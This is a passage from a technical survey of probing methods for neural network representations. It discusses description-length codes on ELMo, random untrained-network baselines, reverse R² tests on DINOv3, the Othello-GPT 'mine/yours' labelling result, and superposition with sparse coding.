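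where the average E is over weights θ drawn from β. A weight that can stay vague costs almost nothing, while a weight that must take an exact and unusual value costs many bits. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours zeros, so training also removed unneeded units from the probe.

Both codes therefore become longer when the rule that links representations to labels is complicated. In the variational code, the probe needs more weights with precise values. In the online code, the probe needs more examples to find the rule, and the labels take more bits to encode until it does.

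The two codes are also related mathematically. An exactly Bayesian probe would average its predictions over all possible weights, in proportion to how plausible they are given the labels so far. If Alice used such a probe and sent one label at a time, the length of the online code would be −log₂ of the evidence, which is the probability the probe assigned to the whole set of labels before training. The variational code can never be shorter than this online code, and how close it comes depends on how well β approximates the exact Bayesian distribution over weights.

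### The codes on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using both real tags and random tags, with each word always given the same random tag. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and they encoded the tags of 950,028 words. ELMo's layer 0 holds word vectors that do not yet depend on context.

| Layer | Tags | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
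|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7 | 173 | 163 |
| 0 | Random | 96.3 | 302 | 267 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5 | 96 | 85 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9 | 515 | 470 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3 | 115 | 103 |
| 2 | Random | 89.4 | 717 | 612 |

On layer 1, the accuracies for real and random tags differ by less than six points, but the online code is more than five times as long for the random tags, at about 0.56 bits per word compared with 0.10. After training with the variational code, the probe for real tags kept 55 of the 1,000 inputs to its second set of weights and 35 of the 1,000 inputs to its third. The probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

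Accuracy on layer 0 is higher for the random tags than for the real ones. With enough training data, it should be, because layer 0 lacks the context that some real tags depend on. Voita and Titov are therefore too harsh when they say that accuracy gives the wrong answer there. Unlike accuracy, the code length also reflects how much more data the probe needs to learn the random tags.

They also claim that description length is stable where accuracy is not. They tested ten probes, with one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units in each. On layer 1, the online code for the real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits. With all ten probes, the code was longer for random tags than for real tags, and layer 1 had the shortest code for real tags. They then repeated the main experiment with five random seeds. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48 against 97.31)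 and lower accuracy with another (97.38 against 97.48), while the code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart.

The evidence from the seeds is convincing, but the evidence from the ten probes is weaker than the claim suggests. Accuracy on the real tags was stable too, varying only from 97.5% to 97.8% on layer 1. Accuracy on the random tags varied more, from 82.0% to 92.7%, but so did the length of the online code for those tags, from 477 to 790 kilobits. The longest codes came from the smallest probes, which had trouble memorising so many arbitrary tags. Description length therefore penalises a poor match between the probe and the task, whether the probe is too small or too complicated, rather than size itself.

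The agreement between the two codes surprised Voita and Titov, because Blier and Ollivier had found that the variational code compressed image labels poorly. The codes did not always agree, though. When Voita and Titov probed another copy of ELMo for the names of people and places, layer 1 did better than layer 2 under the variational code (27 kilobits against 30), while layer 2 did very slightly better under the online code.

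### A curve instead of a number

Description length combines the quality of the predictions and the effort of learning into one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) instead plotted accuracy against complexity. They trained many probes on each representation and kept those that no other probe beat on both measures. These probes form the Pareto frontier, a curve that shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. The area under the curve, called the hypervolume, can summarize it, but they advise researchers to show the curve as well.

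They argued that either end of the curve is misleading by itself. If only simplicity matters, the best representation is often just a serial number for each word, because a word's identity is the most useful single clue to its tag, and the serial number gives it directly. Considering only accuracy turns probing into the engineering problem of building a good tagger.

For part-of-speech tags in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes did better with serial numbers or fastText's word vectors than with BERT at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues blamed the task, because in English, looking up each word's tag in the training data was 86 per cent accurate. They switched to a harder task, finding the head of every word in a sentence, and BERT's advantage appeared. Its hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for serial numbers. In Marathi, however, fastText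 stayed slightly ahead, at 0.27 against 0.25.

Pimentel and colleagues tried several measures of complexity for the horizontal axis. For linear probes, they used the rank of the weight matrix W and its nuclear norm, which roughly measures the overall size of the weights. For MLP probes, they shuffled the labels across all the words in the text and measured accuracy on the training examples, which a probe can still fit by memorising them. These measures capture different things, and they called evaluating a probe's complexity "a very open problem".

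### Choices that remain

Pimentel and colleagues also objected that a code with an explicit prior depends on that prior, and that a researcher can choose a prior that favours whichever probe they like. This objection applies to the variational code. The online code has no explicit prior, but the probe's design, starting weights and training procedure have a similar effect because they determine which rules the probe learns quickly.

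In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) tried to automate the choice of probe. For each representation, they searched linear and MLP probes with different amounts of weight decay and used the one with the highest evidence. For most tasks on single words and pairs of words, this was an MLP. FastText did better than BERT at predicting a verb's tense, while BERT did better at predicting grammatical case in every language but Turkish. The choice of probe still depends on which probes and priors the researcher includes in the search.

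With ordinary training, the length of the online code also depends on the order of the examples and the size of the blocks. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks, the first with 0.1 per cent of the words and the last with half of them. On layer 1, the first block took up only about 5 of the 96 kilobits. In a small dataset, this first block, which is sent with a uniform code, would make up a larger share of the total. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders.

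The amount of data matters most in determining which representation has the shorter code. Suppose a probe on representation A needs 1,000 extra bits while it learns, plus 0.10 bits per label, and a probe on representation B needs 5,000 extra bits, plus 0.05 per label. For n labels, the codes are 1,000 + 0.10n and 5,000 + 0.05n bits long. A's code is shorter below 80,000 labels, and B's is shorter above that.

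Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found such a reversal on ELMo's part-of-speech task. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest code, 12 per cent shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had the shortest, and layer 0's was 75 per cent longer. They proposed that researchers instead fix a target loss and count only the bits above it, or count the examples needed to reach it. With a target of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples and layer 2 about twice as many, while layer 0 did not reach the target even with all the data. Given a large enough dataset, these measures don't depend on its size, but someone has to choose the target.

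Donoway and colleagues, who study the further training of language models, start with the full code length and subtract the length the finished model would need to encode the same number of labels. The difference measures how much the model learned that also helps on new examples. If every label is an independent coin toss, the full code is close to its maximum length, but the difference is about zero because there was nothing to learn. A long code can therefore mean either that the labels are hard to learn or that they are unpredictable.

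### A different quantity

A linear probe's loss estimates a fixed quantity, the minimum loss L*_k for layer k, and more data improves the estimate. Description length has no fixed target because it depends on the learning method and the number of examples as well as the representation. As the number of examples grows, the extra code length from learning is spread over more labels, so for a linear probe that learns well, the code length per label approaches L*_k. Description length therefore measures something different from accuracy rather than correcting it. It suits researchers who want to know how easily a task can be learned from a representation, and it distinguishes representations whose accuracies are nearly equal.

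Description length does not separate the network's contribution from the probe's. A code for real tags can be short partly because the layer makes words easy to recognise. This matters for the dispute over ELMo's layers. Description length ranks layer 1 above layer 2 on real tags, as accuracy usually does. But the gap between the codes for random and real tags is larger on layer 2 (602 kilobits, compared with 419 on layer 1), so ranking by this gap puts layer 2 first, as selectivity did.

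Researchers who use the online code now often report its length as a ratio. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the length of the uniform code by the length of the online code to compare results from datasets of different sizes. The ratio still depends on the amount of data, because a larger dataset gives the probe more labels over which to make up for the extra bits used while it is learning.

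Some studies also return to control tasks. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a model that forecasts time series, says a selective probe should shorten the code for the real labels but not for the control labels, which should need at least about as many bits as a uniform code. Voita and Titov's main probe would fail that test on ELMo's first layer, where it compressed even the random control labels about tenfold.

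## Why can untrained networks score well?

A control task keeps the trained network but randomises the labels. Researchers can also fit the same probe, with the real labels, to a network of the same design with random, untrained weights. The probe's score on that network is the random baseline, and it can be high. Alain and Bengio found this in 2016 when they probed their small handwritten-digit network before training it. The probe's test error fell from 8 per cent at the start of the network to 2 per cent after its random layers. The largest drop came at the first ReLU, the non-linear step that replaces negative values with zero.

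In their untrained 32-layer network, by contrast, the probes' error rose towards chance level with depth. Random layers can therefore either help a linear probe or destroy the signal it needs.

### How random layers help a probe, and how they ruin a signal

A random layer computes many weighted sums with arbitrary weights and applies the non-linear step to each. Nobody designed any of these units for the task, but each one bends the data in a different place, and a probe can combine the bends. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe on the two bits x₁ and x₂ lacked only their product, x₁x₂. Suppose that it gets a unit with weights picked out of the air instead:

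r = max(0, 0.7x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5).

This unit outputs 0.6 when both bits are 1, 0.2 when only x₁ is 1, and 0 in the other two cases. In all four cases, 2.5r − 0.5x₁ equals x₁x₂, so the probe can compute the missing product. Almost any other weights would also work, as long as the unit is zero in some of the four cases and nonzero in others. A probe on a real random layer receives only the layer's outputs, but with enough random units it doesn't need the original bits.

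*The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and Jacques, 2021) proves that if there is a gap between two classes, a large enough network with two random ReLU layers will very probably make them linearly separable. The required size depends on how intricately the classes are arranged. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) extends this to classes that spread out without limit, under some conditions on their shape. Both results show that a flat boundary exists, but a probe still has to find it from a limited number of examples, and a real layer may be much smaller than the theorems require.

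A linear classifier made mistakes on the digits' raw pixels, so random layers had room to improve its accuracy. In the 32-layer network, the labels were perfectly linearly separable from the start, so random layers could only make them harder to separate. Each layer bent the space again, and the boundary between the classes, which had been flat, became more and more crumpled. The boundary still existed, but a linear probe could no longer match its shape. Each layer also had only 128 units, which provided few extra features to make up for the damage.

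A random baseline depends on the network's depth and how its starting weights are set, as well as on the task. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed mathematically that random networks have characteristic depths beyond which a signal hardly travels. Depending on how the random weights are set, either different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, or even similar inputs end up looking unrelated. A signal can travel through any number of layers only near the border between these two regimes.

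### What the probe memorises from an untrained language network

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that the amount of data used to train the probe can determine how good an untrained network looks. They used LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary. They trained some to predict neighbouring words, translate English into German, predict the next sentence or repeat their input, and left others untrained.

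The probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. It predicted either a word's part of speech or its supertag, one of 1,327 finer labels that describe how the word combines with those around it. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The look-up rule gives each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data. The untrained figures are for the first layer of the better of two random networks, and the trained figures are for the best layer of any trained network.

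| Task | Share of the probe's training data | Look-up rule | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained LSTM was only about 3 points behind on parts of speech, and it beat the LSTMs trained to repeat their input. With 1 per cent of the data, it was 20 points behind and did worse than the look-up rule.

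Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising. An untrained LSTM mixes the surrounding words into each vector in an arbitrary but consistent way, so a probe with enough examples can recognise combinations of words and remember their tags. To test this, Zhang and Bowman trained new probes to name a nearby word from a single vector. Probes on the untrained LSTMs did better at this than probes on any trained one. The probes on trained LSTMs therefore had less to memorise but still tagged words more accurately, which is good evidence that training had made grammar easier to extract. The test doesn't measure how much of the 97.0 per cent came from memorisation.

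Untrained networks also help researchers interpret differences between layers. In most of the trained LSTMs, parts of speech were easier to predict from the first layer than from the second, as other researchers had reported for translation models. But the untrained LSTMs showed the same order. In one of them, probe accuracy was 93.8 per cent on the first layer and 90.3 per cent on the second. A difference between layers can therefore come from the design of the network, and a researcher who probes only the trained version can't tell whether it does.

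### Which untrained network?

Comparison with an untrained network can undermine a probing result that has passed other checks. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by choosing a series of chemical reactions. They scored many of the probes by R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Linear probes for eleven chemical properties did well on the trained network, with an R² of 0.996 for molecular size, and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels.

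A S and colleagues ran the same probes on an untrained copy of SynFlowNet. Its scores came within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property. For drug-likeness, which SynFlowNet had learned to maximise, R² was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. All eleven properties follow from the structure of the molecule, which the network receives as its input, and a random network passes on enough of that structure for a linear probe to predict them. Training did change the network, since only the trained version produces good molecules. A S and colleagues conclude that probes for these properties are insensitive to what the network learned.

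They used only one untrained network, which was probably enough for a gap of 0.005 but often isn't. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity with untrained versions of themselves. On sleep stages, the untrained version did as well as the trained one or better for three of six models, and the same was true for emotions. But two untrained networks of the same design differed by 0.030 on average, and in one case by 0.115 (0.857 and 0.741). A researcher who tested only the weaker one could easily have credited training with the difference. Cutting the labelled data to a tenth did not generally favour the trained networks, so the pattern that Zhang and Bowman found in language doesn't hold everywhere.

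The obvious remedy is to use many untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study that found apparent brain activity in a dead fish, turns the baseline into a statistical test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

A low p means that random networks rarely match the trained one. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In BERT, linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the trained network did not score significantly higher than the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it scored significantly higher only at the middle layers. The other layers may still hold plenty of information about parts of speech, because the test measures how much training added, and much of this information is already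 available from the word vectors and survives the random layers.

The answer also depends on which weights a researcher randomises. In another experiment, the language model Pythia-160m had trained word vectors but random weights in all later layers. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. R² was about 0.45 on the word vectors alone, about 0.38 after the last random layer, and somewhat higher in the trained layers. Most of this geographic information was already in the word vectors, which a test with a fully random network would not have shown.

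Training can also push a probe's score below its score on an untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), image networks learned to classify pictures by one feature, such as shape, while colour and texture were irrelevant. Probes for the relevant feature generally did better than on an untrained network, and probes for the irrelevant ones did worse, though still better than chance. Compared only with chance, those lower scores would have made it look as if the network had learned the irrelevant features, when training had partly removed them.

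### Why width is almost enough

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that as networks get wider, a linear probe will succeed on almost any smooth property, whether or not the network has learned it. They use the word "latents" for the properties that generate the data, such as the positions of objects in a drawn scene.

The argument starts from an endless supply of random features, each a fixed function ψ of the input x with its own random weights ω. If a factor z varies smoothly enough with the input, it can be written as an average over the whole supply,

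z(x) = average over ω of β(ω)ψ_ω(x),

where β(ω) says how much each feature counts. A random layer with d units is a sample of d features from this supply. A linear probe can give each unit the weight β(ω)/d (up to a scaling of the features), and its output is then the sample average. This works for the same reason as an opinion poll, where a thousand people chosen at random give a good estimate for a whole country. The average squared error of this probe is at most

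K²S²/d,

where K limits how large a feature can get and S measures how complicated the factor is for features of this kind. Doubling the width halves the bound.

How wide the layer must be depends on S. S may be modest for the position of a bright object on a plain background. For whether a photograph shows a cat, it may be so large that no practical layer would be wide enough, which fits the fact that nobody can classify photographs well with a linear probe on a random network. Like the separation theorems, the argument shows only that good weights exist. Only experiments can settle whether a few hundred or a thousand activations are enough for a given factor.

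### Decodable or dominant?

A successful probe is compatible with two very different representations. In one, the factors account for most of the way the activations vary. In the other, the factors can be read off by a linear probe but make up only a small part of a rich mixture. Kutluozen and colleagues call the first a linear world model and the second a kernel machine. They write the representation as

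f(x) = Az(x) + μ + ε(x),

where z(x) lists the factors, Az(x) is the part of the activations that depends linearly on them, μ is a constant, and ε(x) is everything else. In a linear world model, the variance of ε is small compared with that of Az.

Suppose a layer has 768 activations. Twelve of them are copies of twelve unrelated factors, and the other 756 vary just as much but have no linear relation to the factors. A linear probe recovers all twelve factors perfectly, with an R² of 1, but the factors account for only 1.6 per cent (12/768) of the layer's variance. The usual probe score, which the researchers call forward R², doesn't measure this share, so they propose three further tests.

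Reverse predictivity swaps the two sides and predicts the activations from the factors with the best linear map. Its score is

reverse R² = 1 − (variance of f left unexplained by z) / (total variance of f).

In the example it is 0.016. The score usually has a ceiling below 1, because twelve factors can account for variation along at most twelve directions. The ceiling is the share of the total variance that lies along the representation's twelve leading principal components, the directions in which it varies most. Dividing reverse R² by the ceiling gives the fraction of the attainable variance that the factors explain.

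Spectral concentration measures how closely the factors align with those leading directions. With r factors, researchers take the r leading directions, rescale each to the same variance, and calculate the average fraction of that variance that a linear map from the factors explains. The rescaling prevents one very strong direction from dominating the result.

In the last test, which measures transfer, researchers fit a probe to images in one visual style and apply it to images of similar scenes in another. If the network represents position itself, the same directions should work in both styles, but a probe that relies on patterns peculiar to one style should fail in the other.

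### A simulation in which the answer is known

To check the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with only two factors, the coordinates of a random point in a square. They used random cosine waves to turn each point into 256 numbers, which they fed to networks with two layers of weights. They trained some networks to output the coordinates through a final linear step and left others untrained. Forward R² for the untrained networks approached 1 at a width of about 100, so at that width and above it could not distinguish them from trained ones.

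At a width of 1,024, networks trained with and without weight decay both had a forward R² of 1.000. Reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay, 0.78 without it, and about 0.2 for untrained networks. With weight decay, the two leading directions held 99.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 25 per cent in an untrained network.

Their explanation is that a final linear step needs large weights to read a factor from a direction in which the activations hardly vary. Penalising large weights therefore favours networks that put the factors along directions in which the activations vary a lot. This fits the results, and it implies that two trained networks can solve a task equally well and get identical probe scores while organising their activations quite differently.

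In the simulation, spectral concentration only partly separated the untrained networks from the trained ones, because it reached 0.71 for the untrained networks at the same width. Probes on very wide untrained networks also extrapolated to points further from the centre of the square nearly as well as probes on trained networks did. Reverse R² was the most reliable of these measures.

### DINOv3 on drawn scenes

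The main experiment used DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer from Meta that learned from images without labels. Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one Western. Every scene contains four people and two animals, and their horizontal positions and depths are the twelve factors. Both styles have the same layout, but the drawings look different.

The probes were fitted by ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Forward R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained one, but much of this gap came from the penalty. The activations of untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less variance, so a probe on them needs larger weights to make the same predictions, and the same penalty affects it much more. When the penalty was chosen separately for each network by cross-validation (testing several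 values on held-out parts of the training data), the untrained score doubled to 0.66, while the trained one rose only to 0.91. The trained network kept a clear advantage on the animals, which are small.

A badly fitted probe may also explain the most dramatic evidence that untrained networks score worse than trained ones. *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes* (Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk, 2019) used linear regressions on the representations of Inception v3 to predict simple properties of a picture, such as the share of its pixels that are cyan. The mean squared error was 0.07 on the trained network and about 200,000 on an untrained one. But a share lies between 0 and 1, so always guessing one half would give an error of at most 0.25. The regression on the untrained network had failed, and its error is little guide to what a well-fitted probe could have read there.

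The other tests separate the trained DINOv3 from the untrained one more sharply than forward R² does.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², penalty chosen for each network | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Fraction of the attainable share (underwater scenes) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
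| Correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The two correlations come from averages over all parts of the image, and the other figures come from the network's single summary vector. By these measures, training greatly increased the positions' share of the representation, but only to about a third of the possible maximum. DINOv3 is therefore far from a linear world model of these positions. Its untrained version has a reverse R² of 0.02, close to that of the invented layer in which 12 of 768 activations carry the factors.

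Five other vision transformers gave similar results for reverse R². Transfer was less consistent. For CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, the correlation in the other style was 0.34 for the trained network and 0.31 for the untrained one. Within the DINOv3 family, forward R² rose from 0.86 in the smallest model to 0.91 in the largest, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. In the larger models, the positions were easier to decode but accounted for a smaller share of the variance. On photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28 to 36 per cent of the attainable share, compared with 7 to 11 per cent for untrained networks.

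On small versions of the drawn scenes, a linear probe on the raw pixels had a forward R² of 0.995, better than any of the networks. Reverse R² was 0.17, about the same as for the trained DINOv3, and the positions took 42 per cent of the attainable share, more than in DINOv3's summary vector. So the positions were more prominent in the trained network than in the random ones, but no more prominent than in the image itself. The random baseline is low partly because the random layers had lost some of that prominence.

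Random layers lose less information when the images are simpler. In 3D Shapes, a set of images that each show one object in a plain room, forward R² was 0.96 for DINOv3 with or without training, while reverse R² was 0.11 with training and 0.67 without. Position, size and colour account for most of the pixel differences between these images, and a random network that stays close to its input preserves those differences. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore take a low score to rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but do not take a high score as proof that the network has learned one.

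### What the further tests can miss

Reverse R² and spectral concentration are both linear and based on variance, so they penalize some good encodings, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. A factor that is rarely active adds little variance. An activation that is 1 in one image out of a hundred and 0 otherwise has about 25 times less variance than one that is 1 half the time, even if it is never wrong. The measures also penalize factors encoded in weak directions or in superposition, where a network represents many features with overlapping directions.

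Curved encodings also get a low reverse R². For example, a representation might have only two activations, the cosine and sine of a clock hand's angle, and so contain the angle and nothing else. If the factor is the angle in degrees, from −180 to 180, a linear map from it explains only about 30 per cent of the variance in the activations. Reverse R² rises to 1 if the researcher describes the factor by its cosine and sine instead.

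Kutluozen and colleagues described factors they knew were cyclic with cosines and sines, but they still had to make other choices, such as whether to include categories like the type of shape. On 3D Shapes, the trained DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the untrained one's when they used their main description of the factors. It was 0.08 higher when they described every factor by its position in an ordered list.

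## What does a low score show?

A low score shows that one kind of probe, with one set of labels, could not predict a property from one set of activations. It is much weaker evidence that the network does not represent the property. A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the label, and a bound near zero rules out very little. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe extracts no information about the label from two bits that fully determine it.

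A branch with a high probe error may still hold features that a linear classifier can't use at that point but that become useful further on. Alain and Bengio warned about this in their 2017 manuscript, using a toy network that splits into two branches and then combines them. Linear probes have an error of 0.75 on the first branch, 0.60 on the second and 0.45 on the combination. The combination's error is 0.15 lower than the second branch's, which could be because the first branch contributes useful features or because the combining step makes the second branch's features easier to separate. To find out whether the first branch is useless, an engineer would have to remove it and measure the effect on the network's performance.

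The same caveat applies to their 128-layer network, whose first half they judged useless because probes found no signal there. They did have another reason to suspect those layers, since networks that deep had failed to train without the skip connection.

### Black and white, or mine and yours?

The best-known misleading low score comes from a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict a legal next move. Its only input was the sequence of moves, with each square represented by an arbitrary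 symbol. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

To find out whether the network represented the state of the board, they trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" gives an error of about 47 per cent. The table shows the lowest error in any layer, in per cent.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
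|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| MLP | 25.4 | 1.7 |

The MLP probe hardly beat the linear probe on the untrained network, so the MLP's own learning can't explain its success on the trained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

A small change of labels overturned this. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it was the opponent's. The paper also gave scores for the old labels. These are the best accuracies in any layer, in per cent.

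| Labels | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0 |
| Black, white, empty | MLP | 98.7 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6 |

At every layer, the linear probe with the new labels did better than the MLP with the old ones. Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network predicts both players' moves, so it represents whether a disc has the current player's colour. The rule for a legal move is the same on every turn when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", whereas black and white swap roles each turn.

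As in the exclusive-or example, an MLP can work out a disc's colour from its owner and whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't. Even with the old labels, two linear probes would have been enough, one for Black's turns and one for White's, because the two labellings coincide within each set of turns.

The first linear probes probably identified almost perfectly which squares were occupied, but picked up almost nothing about the colour of the discs. About 53 per cent of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 per cent of the time, which is close to the accuracy both groups found.

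The labels are thus part of the instrument, just as the probe family is. A researcher can't try every labelling, but if an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails, that is a reason to look for a better labelling. However, someone who tries hundreds of labellings may find one that works by luck. "Mine" and "yours" are unlikely to be a lucky find, since they follow from the rules of the game, but their random baseline is less satisfactory. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of 37 per cent at best on an untrained network, well below the 53 per cent for always answering "empty". The probe was probably badly fitted, so its score is a poor guide to how accurately a linear probe could predict the new labels from an untrained network.

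Ordinary linear probes also treat each square separately, although the squares form a board. With three rows of weights for each of the 64 squares and 512 activations, they need 98,304 weights. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector r_s for each square s, one vector f_c for each label c, and a linear map that turns the activations into a small table B. The score of a label on a square is

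score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c.

This probe used 52 numbers per square and two per label, and was about 99 per cent accurate with only 56,582 weights. For each square and label, the score is still a weighted sum of the activations, so these probes are a subset of ordinary linear probes.

Most of the saving comes from a redundancy in the ordinary probes. The softmax depends only on the differences between the three scores, so two rows of weights per square are enough, or 65,536 weights in total. The rest comes from describing each square with 52 numbers instead of 64, and this part of the saving suggests that the squares share structure. The learned square vectors are also arranged in a way that follows the rows and columns of the board.

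### More features than dimensions

Even with the right labels, a linear probe can fail because of superposition, where a network stores more features than it has activations by letting their directions overlap. A network with 1,000 activations has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied very small networks, including one that had to store five features in two activations. When the features were often active, the network stored only the two most important. When each was rarely active, it stored more than two, but they interfered with each other, and filtering out the interference required a non-linear step.

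The difficulty for a linear probe appears with as few as three features and two activations. Suppose each feature has a strength between 0 and 1, at most two are active at once, and the network adds them up along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The probe has to classify whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Activations | Feature 1 above 0.5? |
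|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | (0.1, 0.87) | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | (0.1, −0.87) | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | (0.1, 0) | No |

The third point lies exactly halfway between the first two, so no straight line can separate it from them. Yet the activations contain all three strengths. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and the sector a point falls in shows which features are active. A non-linear rule can find the sector and then calculate the strengths exactly.

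If features 1 and 3 never occur together in the probe's training examples, the weighted sum y₁ + 0.58y₂ of the two activations equals the strength of feature 1 whenever that feature is active and is never positive otherwise. A linear probe can therefore classify these examples perfectly. In the second row of the table, where features 1 and 3 do occur together, the same sum is −0.4 instead of 0.6, and the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as absent.

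Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that researchers routinely confuse two claims: that the activations are a weighted sum of the features, and that a weighted sum of the activations can recover each feature. The first can be true without the second, as in the example. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* describes the converse case, where a linear probe succeeds although most of the representation is not linear in the factors.

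Barin-Pacela and colleagues recommend sparse coding as an alternative. For each input, it searches for a small set of feature directions, and a strength for each, that add up to the observed activations. They then apply a linear probe to these strengths instead of to the activations. They tested the method on artificial data, holding back some combinations of features for the final test. With up to 500 features, sparse coding was 92 per cent accurate on the new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe on the activations.

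Sparse coding's weakness is that it must first learn the directions. Accuracy stayed at about 97 per cent even with 10,000 features when the researchers supplied the true directions. But sparse coding learned that many directions poorly on its own, and its accuracy fell below the linear probe's. Sparse autoencoders, a popular and faster substitute, gave no consistent advantage over probing the activations directly.

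On real language models, the two approaches perform almost equally well. Across eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.79 per cent and linear probes 95.62. These tasks don't hold out any combinations of concepts, and according to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark does. Their work therefore shows how a linear probe can fail under superposition, but not how often this happens in a language model.

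Their theoretical reason for expecting trouble is the result in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear decoding needs far more dimensions than non-linear decoding. For a million features with 100 active at once, they calculate that non-linear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear ones about 20,000, whereas a typical language model has 4,096. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors. The formulas also describe the worst case, in which one linear decoder must recover every feature, whichever combination is active.

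Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a typical combination instead. If the feature directions are random, the number of dimensions that linear decoding needs grows in proportion to the number of active features, and no longer with roughly its square. The reason is that interference from many unrelated features largely cancels out. With 100 features fully active in 4,096 dimensions, the interference with the reading of any one feature has a standard deviation of about

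√(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16,

compared with a signal of 1. A threshold at 0.5 would then give a false alarm in about 0.07 per cent of cases. For someone testing a single feature on a balanced set of examples, this is an excellent probe. For someone who wants a list of all the active features, it is nearly useless, because among a million features it would produce about 700 false alarms along with the 100 real ones.

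Superposition is unlikely to explain why a probe for one common property scores near chance. It is a more plausible explanation when the directions of related features overlap heavily, or when the test contains combinations of features that the training examples lacked.

### Do linear scores undervalue some image models?

In research on image models, a low linear probe score can make one training method look worse than another. Many of these models are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without labels. To compare them, researchers commonly use linear evaluation, in which they freeze each model and train a linear probe on its final representation to classify ImageNet photographs.

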